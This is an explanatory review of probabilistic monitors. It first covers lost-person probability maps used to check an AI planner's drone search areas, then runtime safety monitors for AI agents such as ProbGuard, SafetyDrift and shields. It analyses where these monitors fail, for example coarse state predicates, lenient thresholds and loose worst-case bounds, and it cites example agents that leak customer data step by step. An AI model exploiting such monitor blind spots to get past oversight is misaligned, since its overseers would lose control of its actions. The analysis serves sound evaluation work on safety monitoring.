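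The handbook takes its statistics from the records of rescue agencies and volunteer groups, and sorts them by the kind of person and what they were doing. *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* (Sava, Twardy and colleagues, 2015) reproduces its distances for hikers. In temperate mountains, searchers found half of the 568 hikers within 1.9 km of the point where planning began, and 95% within 11.3 km. In temperate flat country, the distances were 1.1 km and 6.1 km. The table for dry flat country is based on only 58 cases.

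The choice of category can matter a lot. William Syrotuck, an early researcher, put all elderly people in one category, but later work by Ken Hill in Nova Scotia showed that healthy elderly people and people with dementia needed separate ones. The description of the elderly man with the glasses doesn't include whether he has dementia. If the monitor uses the wrong profile, its numbers may be accurate for a different sort of person than the one who is lost.

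The recorded distances also suggest a possible weakness in the reachability weight. As time passes, more ground comes within reach and gets a high weight, although many missing people stay close to where they started. At 4 km/h, a man could walk 12 km in three hours. If a model spread its probability evenly over a circle of that radius, only 2.5% would fall within 1.9 km, where searchers found half of the hikers in temperate mountains. dbS-SAR's handbook describes an 81-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease whom searchers found dead on the fourth day, only 0.6 km from his nursing facility.

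Barriers and attractive features make the Notre Dame distribution less even than that circle. The group also tested it at elapsed times of 90 minutes or less, when the problem is smaller. But the published description of the model includes no tendency for the lost person to stop or stay near the start, so the model probably spreads the probability too widely in longer searches.

### How well such models predict where people are

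Sava and colleagues tested three simpler models on 376 real searches in Arizona, New York and Yosemite National Park. The first drew rings around the starting point, using the handbook's distances. The second counted how many watersheds a person would have to cross, since the ridges between them are obstacles to walking. The third combined the first two.

Each model produced a map 25 km on a side, and the researchers checked how much of it had a higher probability than the place where searchers had actually found the person. If r is that fraction, with half of any ties included, the score is

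score = (0.5 − r) / 0.5

A perfect map scores close to 1, a random one averages 0, and one that rates the person's actual location as the least likely scores close to −1. The ring model averaged 0.78, the watershed model 0.61 and the combined model 0.81.

A score of 0.78 is much better than chance, but searchers who worked through the map from the most to the least likely place would still cover 11% of it on average (r = 0.11), or about 69 square kilometres, before reaching the person. Some very bad predictions pull this average up, so a typical search would cover less. The ring model scored 0.84 in New York but only 0.63 in Arizona, where the results varied most from one search to another.

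Adding terrain helped, but not by much. The combined model's advantage over the rings was statistically significant overall but not in Arizona. Sava and colleagues took their watershed counts from past searches in the same three regions they used for scoring, which may have slightly inflated the combined model's score. The watersheds were large, at least 3,000 acres each, so a finer map of barriers might do better. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues use such a map but have not published a score for it on past searches.

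Sava and colleagues hoped that an open scoring website would encourage others to test their models, and that scores would rise above 0.9 within a year. The operators of the website, MapScore, eventually suspended it because few people used it, according to its project page. Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw (2025), in *Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations*, report that Australian agencies still use the rings, and say they found no evidence that searchers use more elaborate spatial models.

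Dacey and colleagues built one of these models by giving GPS trackers to volunteer hikers, analysing when the hikers left the path or turned back, and using the results to simulate thousands of possible journeys. They say they validated the model on real incidents, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. Volunteers on a planned walk may also behave differently from people who are lost. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Modeling Human Movement in the Wilderness* (2025), instead simulates what lost people do to find their way again, such as following a trail, backtracking or staying put. Rules like these could correct a travel-time model's tendency to keep spreading outward.

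*SAREnv*, the newer open benchmark, has 60 search scenarios in Europe, 15 for each of four kinds of terrain. Its probability map multiplies the likelihood of each type of feature by the likelihood of each distance from the starting point. Grøntved and colleagues compared three curves for the distances and found that a log-normal curve, which has a long tail for the few people who travel far, fitted best. They treat distance and feature type as independent and ignore how long the person has been missing.

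The benchmark is useful for comparing flight paths once such a map exists, but it cannot show whether the map is accurate, because its software places the simulated lost people according to the map. If the map gives trails too much probability, the software will place too many people on trails too. Users can also scatter some of the people at random, which tests how well a flight path performs when the map is partly wrong.

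Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame used the actual locations from three Yosemite cases. Their simulated drones found the person in about 87% of runs over 1.5 square kilometres and about 75% to 91% over 3.8 square kilometres, depending on the number of drones. Three cases are too few to establish how good the map was, and both search areas were far smaller than the 625 square kilometres that Sava and colleagues scored.

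The scores on real searches depend only on the order in which a map ranks places, so two maps with the same order get the same score even if one gives its best place a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10. The published results therefore support using such models to rank search areas, but they give much less support for the sizes of the probabilities, which the monitor uses to calculate the ratio to top and the normalised entropy.

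## Scoring a plan by its rank and its relative magnitude

The Notre Dame monitor scores each area on the planner's list in two ways. The percentile rank is the area's position in the model's ordering, and the ratio to top is its score as a fraction of the best score.

### Two measures and three distributions

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues sort the areas by score and give the best a percentile rank of 1 and the worst a rank of 0. They don't print a formula for the places in between, but the natural one spaces them evenly. With n areas, the area in place k from the top has

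r = (n − k) / (n − 1)

The ratio to top is

ρ = q(proposed area) / q(best area)

where q is the average probability per unsearched cell, so an area with a ratio of 0.60 has 60% as much probability per cell as the best one.

Three invented distributions show how differently the two measures can behave:

| Scores | Proposed area | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | second best | 0.75 | 0.60 |
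| 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | worst | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.90, then 99 areas that share 0.10 almost equally | second best | 0.99 | 0.001 |

For the scores that start at 0.50, both measures give the second area a middling result, which seems right. In the nearly flat distribution, the last area scores only 0.04 below the best, and a small error in the model could reverse the whole order, yet the rank alone would rate that area as very poor. Where one area has 0.90, its score is almost 900 times the second area's, but the rank alone rates the second area highly because it scores above 98 of the other 99. The remaining areas have nearly the same score as the second, yet their ranks go down to 0.

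Exact ties make this worse. If 20 areas each score 0.05, they all have a ratio of 1. A program that sorts them and breaks ties by name would still spread their ranks from 1 to 0, and Lake-5 would outrank Trail-10 because L comes before T. Giving tied areas their average rank, 0.5 here, avoids the problem. Sava and colleagues treated ties similarly when they scored maps, but the Notre Dame paper doesn't specify a rule.

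Ranks can misrepresent relative magnitudes, a problem search planners knew about long before anyone used ranks to check an AI system. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003), a review for the US Coast Guard, illustrates it with sand on a gymnasium floor. The floor has four regions, which hold about 55%, 27%, 14% and 5% of the sand. Ranking them by amount and giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points implies shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Dividing these shares by the regions' areas makes the sand look thicker in the second region than in the first, when the reverse is true, so a sweeper with only five minutes would start in the wrong region.

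Cooper and colleagues suggest a remedy close to the ratio to top. They cite D. H. Wagner, who had helped the US Navy look for sunken objects. In 1989 Wagner described maps that scored each cell from 1 to 10 relative to the most probable cell. A cell with a score of 9 was 90% as likely to contain the object as the most probable cell.

The ratio can also be misleading, because it doesn't reflect how many better options there are. The second area in the first distribution has a ratio of 0.60 and only one area ahead of it. If instead 80 of 100 areas share the top score and the other 20 each score 0.60 times as much, a plan to search one of those 20 has the same ratio but a rank of at most 0.19. Searching either area next gives up 40% of the best available score. In the first case, though, the drones would probably have gone there soon anyway, so the planner has only got the order wrong. In the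 second, 80 better areas should come first, and the drones might never have needed to search the chosen one.

The ratio also depends heavily on the top score. If the model overestimates one area by 20% and underestimates an equally likely one by 20%, the second gets a ratio of 0.67 instead of 1. The more areas there are, the more likely it is that part of the highest score's lead comes from overestimation. An inflated top score lowers every other area's ratio but lowers their ranks by at most one place.

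### Whether the two measures are independent

Within a single search, a plan's rank and relative magnitude come from the same list of scores. An area with a higher score has both a better rank and a higher ratio, so the two measures never disagree about which of two areas is better. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues write that the measures convey "orthogonal information", but this is not strictly true within a single search, because knowing one gives some clue to the other.

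An area can be good enough on one measure but not on the other. Suppose a monitor accepts only areas that have at least 0.5 on both. In the example whose first score is 0.50, three areas pass on rank and two on ratio, so the ratio is the stricter test. Where one area has a score of 0.90, only that area passes on ratio, although 50 pass on rank. In the nearly flat distribution, rank is the stricter test, because all five areas pass on ratio but only three on rank.

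The ratio therefore guards against accepting a plan that ranks well but has a tiny score. It doesn't stop the rule from rejecting a good plan with a poor rank. In the nearly flat distribution, the area at 0.18 fails on rank, however high its ratio. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues rightly warn that rank alone can mislead when a distribution is flat, but their rule accepts a plan only if it passes on both measures. A good area with a poor rank benefits instead from the rule becoming more lenient as the normalised entropy rises. "Complementary" would describe the two measures more accurately than "orthogonal".

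An error in the model also affects both measures. In the earlier example with four cells, the lake shore behind the river came last, with a rank of 0 and a ratio of 0.03. If the map omits the river, the shore moves up to second place, and its rank and ratio both rise to 0.67. The same omission raised both scores, so an operator might mistake one error for two pieces of evidence for the plan.

### When every option is poor

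The candidate with the highest probability under the model always has a rank of 1 and a ratio of 1, even if the man is very unlikely to be there. The ratio catches only candidates that are weak compared with that one, although Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues say that it catches those that are weak "in absolute terms".

Cooper and colleagues work through a case that shows why this matters. A missing person has a 90% chance of being inside the search area and a 10% chance of being somewhere else. Searchers cover the whole area with a 90% chance of spotting the person, and find nothing. The chance that the person is inside is now

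0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47

so the person is slightly more likely to be somewhere else. Suppose the search area has three parts of equal size, with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. After the search, these fall to about 0.21, 0.16 and 0.11. The best option is now only about half as likely as it was, but all the ranks and ratios are the same as before. If the man with the broken glasses had caught a bus out of the region, the monitor could keep approving searches of its favourite area in the same way. The Notre Dame scores add up to 1 across the search areas and leave no room for that possibility.

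Relative scores are still suitable for choosing between areas. Cooper and colleagues point out that adding a category for the rest of the world doesn't change where searchers should go next, because nobody can search it as they would a hillside. The category is relevant to deciding whether to keep searching the region at all.

For that decision, they recommend keeping a second set of figures that the planner never rescales. After the search above, the three parts would have 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The current probabilities are higher because the search has ruled out some of the alternatives. The unscaled figures shrink with each fruitless search, and Cooper and colleagues argue that this should prompt planners to recheck the evidence and assumptions behind the map. A monitor could show the operator the total of the unscaled figures, 0.09 here, next to its relative scores.

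Another approach is to score each option separately. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the chance that each container holds the object a robot is seeking. The method deliberately doesn't rescale these chances to sum to 1, so a container's score doesn't depend on the other containers. If the best container has a chance of only 0.05, that low score is a warning, whereas its ratio to top would be 1. For a missing man, who can be in only one place, the separate chances must sum to no more than 1, and the remainder is the chance that he is outside the region.

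The favourite can also be the wrong choice because of what the score measures. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, searchers on foot must choose between two segments:

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Size | 0.667 km² | 1 km² |
| Probability per km² | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Ground effectively searched per hour | 0.060 km² | 0.025 km² |
| Chance of success per hour of searching | 0.027 | 0.015 |

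Segment B has twice the probability of segment A and a higher density, but the searchers can move faster and see further in A, so they should start there. A monitor would give A a ratio of 0.50 if it used probability and 0.75 if it used density. If it used the chance of success per hour, it would rank A first and give B a ratio of 0.56. The Notre Dame score is a density, so it would rank B first. The monitor's separate cost check doesn't change that order.

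### Borders and the number of candidates

Redrawing the border of one area can change the verdict on another. Suppose three areas of 40 cells each have total probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If the monitor scores them by these totals, the second area has a ratio of 0.75. Splitting the first area into two halves of 0.20 each makes the second area joint top with a ratio of 1, although the man is no more likely to be there.

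The Notre Dame monitor avoids this problem because it uses averages per cell. After an even split of the first area, each half still averages 0.010 per cell, so the second area keeps its ratio of 0.75. The second area's rank can still fall, because two areas are now ahead of it instead of one.

An uneven split changes the ratio as well. Suppose the first area's probability is divided so that the 20 cells nearest a trail hold 0.30 and the other 20 hold 0.10. The half by the trail then averages 0.015 per cell, and the second area's ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.50. In general, splitting the highest-scoring area helps the other areas if scores are sums, but hurts them or makes no difference if scores are averages, because at least one part of any area has an average at least as high as that of the whole.

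In land searches, the borders of search areas often have little to do with where the person might be. According to Cooper and colleagues, planners who follow the manuals choose borders that are easy to find on the ground and areas that a team can search in four to six hours, then assign probabilities to these areas. Cooper and colleagues would have planners map where the person could be before dividing the map into areas for the teams. Notre Dame's borders follow the terrain, which affects where people go, but how many pieces k-means splits a large wood into is still a design choice.

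Search areas of equal size would avoid some of these difficulties. Wagner's team divided the sea floor into a regular grid, where the cell with the highest probability always has the highest density too. On land, a drone can search square cells more easily than a ground team, which has to find their edges. Small cells would make poor search tasks, but a monitor could use them to score plans while the planner keeps using the named areas.

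Another weakness of the rank is that it improves when the map includes more bad options. In the distribution that starts at 0.50, the area with a probability of 0.03 comes last of five and has a rank of 0. If the region grows to include 95 more areas that the man almost certainly couldn't have reached, the same area comes fifth of 100 and its rank rises to 0.96, while its ratio stays at 0.06.

One of Notre Dame's test regions covered about 1 square kilometre and another about 66. If the average search area were 0.05 square kilometres, the small region would have 20 areas and the large one 1,320. A minimum rank of 0.9 would then let through the best two areas in the small region and the best 132 in the large one. A fixed minimum rank is therefore much more lenient in a large region, where the check has to depend mostly on the ratio.

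### Plans with several parts

The Notre Dame monitor evaluates each area on the planner's list separately, so the list has no combined score and its order does not affect the verdicts.

Giving each area its own verdict exposes a weak choice that a score for the whole list can mask. In the distribution invented earlier, Trail-10 had 0.40, Trail-11 had 0.25 and Lake-5 had 0.05. Suppose three other areas have 0.10 each. The planner's list then covers 0.70, and the best possible list of three covers 0.75, so the whole list would score 93% of the maximum. But Lake-5's own ratio, 0.05 to Trail-10's 0.40, is only 0.125.

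But judging each area separately can penalise areas that come late in a good list too heavily. If a plan searches the three most probable areas in order, using the distribution that starts at 0.50, the third area has a ratio of 0.24. That may be low enough to trigger an alert or a rejection, even though no better third choice exists. If drones have an 80% chance of spotting the man when they search the area he is in, and they find nothing in the first two areas, the three probabilities become 0.10, 0.06 and 0.12 before rescaling. The third area is then the most probable.

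A fairer method would compare each area with the best option left at that point, assuming the earlier searches found nothing. With the same detection chance, the plan to search the best three areas in order would score 1, 1 and 1. The list for the glasses would score 1, 1 and 0.5, because an area with 0.10 would be a better third choice than Lake-5. The method would also penalise a bad order. The best three areas in reverse order would score 0.24, 0.60 and 1.

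The order of the areas affects how soon a search succeeds. Suppose one drone searches three areas, takes 20 minutes for each, and never misses anyone. It has a 92% chance of finding the man within an hour whether it starts with the best area or the worst of the three. When it finds him, the search takes an average of about 32 minutes if it starts with the best area and about 48 if it starts with the worst. In the Notre Dame system, the order matters less when the task goes to the shared pool, because several drones can then work at the same time.

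A list also leaves out the flying between areas, which can use much of a drone's battery. Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, score whole routes instead. They add up the probabilities of the cells that the drones visit:

Z = Σ p(j) · y(j)

Here p(j) is the probability of cell j and y(j) is the number of visits to it. Their program looks for the routes with the highest Z that stay within limits on flight time and battery power.

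A monitor could compute a ratio to top for a whole plan by dividing the proposed route's Z by the highest Z that any route could reach with the same time and battery. This ratio would account for travel and wouldn't depend on the borders of named areas. However, the formula for Z counts repeat visits at full value. Two visits to a cell with probability 0.50 give a Z of 1.00, while one visit each to cells with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30 gives 0.80. If a drone has an 80% chance of spotting the man on each visit to the cell he is in, the chance of finding him is 0.48 on the first route and 0.64 on the second, so the route with the lower Z is better. Dantas and colleagues lower a cell's probability after a fruitless visit, but only for the next round of planning. A monitor would have to discount the second visit within the same plan.

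The monitor would also need to know the best possible route, which is hard to find when there are many cells. Dantas and colleagues run several approximate methods in parallel to look for it. If these miss the best route, the monitor divides by too small a number and the planner's route looks better than it is. This mistake is detectable from the ratio only when the ratio is above 1, so a ratio of 0.95 could be too high without any sign of it.

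Dantas and colleagues offer a second version of the problem, in which the drones fly as short a distance as possible while collecting a minimum amount of probability. This minimum is relative to the map, because each cell's probability is expressed as a fraction of the map's total. A route can therefore meet the minimum even when the missing person is probably somewhere off the map.

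## Scoring a plan by its probability of ending in harm

Rank and ratio to top measure how promising a search area is compared with the others. Most other probabilistic monitors estimate how likely the machine is to reach an unsafe state, such as a collision, a fire or a leak of private data. This score is absolute, so a 7% chance of harm is still 7% even if every alternative is worse.

### A small Markov chain

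The usual tool is a discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the current state, not on how the machine got there.

In an invented example, a drone cruises above the trees in the Start state, flies between them in Risky, has crashed in Unsafe and has landed in Done. Once it enters Unsafe or Done, it stays there.

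| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Risky | 0.2 |
| Start | Done | 0.8 |
| Risky | Unsafe | 0.3 |
| Risky | Start | 0.7 |

Let h be the probability of ever reaching Unsafe. Then

h(Start) = 0.2 × h(Risky)

h(Risky) = 0.3 + 0.7 × h(Start)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h(Start) = 0.06 + 0.14 × h(Start), so h(Start) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 0.07 and h(Risky) ≈ 0.35. Most of the 0.07 comes from drones that crash the first time they descend between the trees. The rest comes from drones that climb out safely but crash on a later descent.

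A monitor that requires a 0.9 chance of staying safe lets the drone continue from Start, where the chance is 0.93, and stops it in Risky, where the chance is 0.65. The monitor can also check a proposed action by scoring the state it would lead to, so a proposal to descend from Start into Risky would score 0.65. To score a whole plan, the monitor would need the probabilities that apply when the drone follows that plan, which may differ from those for its usual behaviour.

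Requirements of this kind are much older than language-model agents. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) describes a planner that aims for a plan with at least a 1 − ε chance of reaching its goal, where the user chooses ε. The idea comes from engineers of risky systems, who often set a maximum failure rate when they cannot put a value on every outcome. The probability covers the whole plan, including its backup routes, but the planner calculates it itself, and "failure" means missing the goal rather than causing harm.

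Their example also shows how assuming independence can make a plan look safer than it is. A skier can drive to either of two resorts. There is a 0.1 chance of a blizzard, and each road is open with a probability of 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. Each road is therefore closed about 9% of the time. If the closures were independent, both roads would be closed less than 1% of the time, but because one blizzard can close both, the true figure is about 8%. A plan that uses the second road as a backup would seem to meet a 95% target but would miss it.

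### ProbGuard: learning a chain from the agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chains to monitor AI agents. It was the only study in the *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) survey that treated safety as a matter of probability.

The main example is a household robot that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a package from the porch. Each task is harmless on its own, but doing them together can start a fire, so the safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

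The robot's full situation has too many details for a chain, so an expert reduces it to a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates. In this example, the predicates are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is a state. The researchers record many runs of the agent, called traces, and count how often it moves from one state to another. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on at the next step, so the estimated probability of that transition is 0.17.

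A small set of traces will miss some transitions, and a plain count would give these a probability of zero. For the household robot, ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that could physically happen. If a state has three possible successors with counts of 20, 10 and 0, their probabilities become 21/33, 11/33 and 1/33.

While the agent is working, the monitor identifies its current state and looks up

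P_safe = P(the agent never reaches an unsafe state | current state)

ProbGuard intervenes if P_safe is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In the stove example, P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the task or add a warning to the agent's prompt that includes the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition. After a warning, the agent may turn the stove off before leaving.

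ProbGuard scores only the current state. If the stove is on, a plan to turn it off and a plan to walk to the porch get the same score, which reflects what the robot usually did next in the recorded runs.

P_safe also depends on the choice of predicates. With the three above, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so both have the same P_safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly coarse predicates can bias the estimates. For traffic rules with a time limit, they add a countdown to the state, which solves this problem but makes the chain larger.

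### ProbGuard's results in homes and on roads

For the household tests, Wang and colleagues used simulated tasks and an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 traces. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their results:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Cut in unsafe runs | Cut in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
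| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard cut unsafe runs by 94% but also cut completed tasks by 82%. A monitor that stopped runs at random would cut both by about the same proportion, so ProbGuard was only slightly more selective than random stopping, and most of its safety came from stopping nearly all runs.

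Warnings gave a much better balance, because the agent could correct its plan and carry on. However, some of this benefit may come simply from reminding the agent of the safety rule. A comparison with warnings at random moments would show how much the probabilities contribute, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the car broke a traffic rule or had a collision, and ProbGuard gave a warning beforehand every time. The researchers also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

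| Threshold θ | Warning time before the violation | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38-second warning is therefore not very impressive, since the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more useful. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead, and a single check takes about a tenth of a second.

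A threshold of 0.3 lets the car continue until the estimated chance of a violation exceeds 70%. A 70% chance of a collision would be unacceptable if the figure were accurate, so the threshold makes sense only if the chain greatly overestimates the danger of ordinary driving. One likely reason for such an overestimate is that the violation scenarios came from a tool for generating traffic violations. Wang and colleagues call the probabilities well calibrated but don't compare them with how often violations happened.

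The researchers also used only 30 traces for each chain. They calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks to be 95% confident that an estimate of P_safe is within 0.1 of the true value. They present the results as a test of usefulness, not as a certification.

### SafetyDrift: scoring the next action

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) also learn a chain from the agent's own runs, but they score the agent's next action. In their example, an agent is asked to share a summary of customer feedback with a team. It looks up customer records, reads the emails, saves the data to a file and sends a summary that includes the raw data. Each step seems reasonable, but together they leak customer data.

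The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The 60 possible combinations fall into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The recorded data sensitivity and tool power never decrease, so the combination preserves some of the agent's history. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor finds the resulting risk level and looks up the probability of a violation within five steps.

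The five-step limit is necessary because this chain has no equivalent of Done. Without the limit, the agent would keep working forever, and the probability of an eventual violation would be 1 from every state.

The researchers recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, across 40 tasks. When they combined all the tasks, the mild level looked more dangerous than the critical one, with a 46% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 30%. This was because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain for each of four types of task. The chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level is 85% in communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging.

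On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 36 of the 38 violations (95%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (12%). A language model that evaluated each action together with the previous ones detected 58% of the violations and raised false alarms on 47% of the safe runs.

But a much simpler rule would probably have done as well as the chain. Across all the recorded runs, violations occurred in 100% of communication runs, 80% of data-handling runs and 3% to 4% of the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept these proportions when they chose the test runs, so the test set should contain about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms, the same as the monitor.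 The chain may still help decide when to step in, but the test doesn't show that it adds much to knowing the type of task.

The labels may also exaggerate the danger of communication tasks. They record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed all the private details could still count as having leaked them.

### Sound bounds for tools that make mistakes

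A monitor can estimate the risk of an action without learning how the agent usually behaves. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, using the record of what the agent has done so far. Its probabilities describe the files and tools, such as how often a redaction program fails to remove private data. Engineers can measure such error rates in advance.

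In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and proposes to email the result to an outside company. File A has a 0.9 chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 0.2 chance, and the redaction program fails with a probability of 0.1. If these are all independent, the chance that sensitive data from A survives is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.272

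But they may not be independent, just as the two roads in the skiing example were not. In the worst case, the redaction program fails only when A is sensitive, so the chance that sensitive data survives is 0.10. If this also never happens when B is sensitive, the two chances simply add up:

0.10 + 0.20 = 0.300

A monitor that blocks any email with at least a 0.30 chance of a leak would block this one if it used the worst case and allow it if it assumed independence.

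The worst-case figure is an upper bound on the true risk, provided the error rates are correct. Computing it exactly requires checking every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

The method was tested on 197 sequences of computer commands and 377 records of agents using tools. With limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. In the command sequences, a method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the actions it should have blocked. The new method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on these tasks.

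These figures measure how closely the approximation matches the exact worst case, not how well it predicts real leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates at random and left out tasks that were too large for the exact calculation.

The bound also becomes less useful as a task gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 0.02 chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the email at any limit. Information about how the files are related can tighten the bound, but someone has to supply that information.

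### Interval hidden Markov models

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift treat each transition probability as a single number, even if they have seen the transition only a few times. Suppose engineers have seen the drone leave Risky ten times, and three of those flights ended in a crash. The estimate is 0.3, but the true probability could easily be 0.1 or 0.5, which would put the chance of a crash from Start anywhere from 0.02 to 0.11. The drone meets the 0.9 safety requirement if the probability is 0.3 but fails it if the probability is 0.5.

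*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) carries such ranges through the whole calculation. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the monitor has to infer the true state from noisy observations. In its example, a plane is landing while vehicles cross the runway, and the plane's cameras show only roughly where the vehicles are. The monitor reports the highest risk given by any model that fits the ranges.

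The monitor scores the current situation using the observations so far. It learns its model from simulated runs of the system it will monitor, and more runs make the ranges narrower. The learning program directs new runs to the situations where the risk is most uncertain, rather than to common situations it already models well.

In a simulation of two robots that could collide, a monitor with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it, as intended. Skurka and colleagues prove that the interval monitor never underestimates the risk relative to an ideal monitor with the same observations. The proof assumes that the model has the right states and that the true probabilities lie within the ranges. When they left some variables out of a model of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated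 the risk too. On the larger airport model, none of the methods they tried came close to the ideal monitor.

A monitor can overestimate the risk of most plans and still be unsafe if it underestimates the risk of the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested a filter that scores each action by the highest probability of harm that any of several plausible theories of the world gives it. At lenient settings, the filter often overestimated the probability of harm for fairly safe actions but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

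### Fixed limits, relative limits and accumulated risk

A harm score also depends on what the agent is assumed to do next. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, monitors called shields block dangerous actions. A shield typically scores an action by the chance of avoiding harm if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. By this measure, leaving the kitchen with the stove on is fairly safe, because the robot could come straight back and turn it off. ProbGuard's chain would rate the same situation as dangerous if the robot usually forgot to come back.

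*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safe autonomous systems, defines a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. An action passes if

P(avoid harm after this action) ≥ λ × P(avoid harm after the safest action)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6 and the safest action has a 0.75 chance of avoiding harm, every action with at least a 0.45 chance passes. A fixed limit of 0.6 would block an action with a 0.5 chance. If the safest action had only a 0.55 chance, the fixed limit would block everything, while the relative rule would allow any action with at least a 0.33 chance.

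*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this relative rule with a fixed limit. Its shield first allows only actions whose chance of avoiding harm meets the limit. If none does, it allows actions within a small margin of the safest, so the agent can still act. With a limit of 0.9, a margin of 0.05 and a best available chance of 0.75, it would allow actions with at least a 0.70 chance of avoiding harm.

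A fixed limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes seven actions, each with a 0.1 chance of causing harm, has about a 0.52 chance of causing harm overall. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses this by adding up how much more risk the agent has taken than the safest agent would have. One version of its shield lets the agent choose freely until this total exceeds a budget. The paper also proves that, when outcomes are uncertain, no shield can combine the strongest guarantee of safety with the strongest guarantee of not interfering unnecessarily.

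### Choosing between absolute and relative scores

An absolute harm score helps decide whether to act at all, while the Notre Dame scores help decide whether a search area is a reasonable choice among those available. A fixed minimum would work badly for search areas, because in a large region even the best one may have only a 0.05 chance of containing the man. A monitor that required a 0.5 chance would reject every search just when the team knew least about where he was. For harm, a purely relative limit would be too lenient, because it would approve the least dangerous action however dangerous it was.

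The two kinds of score also need different data. To estimate the probability of harm, engineers must define the unsafe states and collect either measured error rates or many runs of the system. Thirty runs without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate of almost 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 accident-free runs. Engineers can use fewer runs with a Markov chain, which combines steps from different runs, but only if the future depends on the current state alone. If the agent's behaviour changes, for instance because its language model is replaced, they may have to collect the runs again.

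Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues score a search area without any of this. Their model uses the map, the case details and published research, so it can score a new planner's plans with no recorded runs, but it contains no information about crashes.

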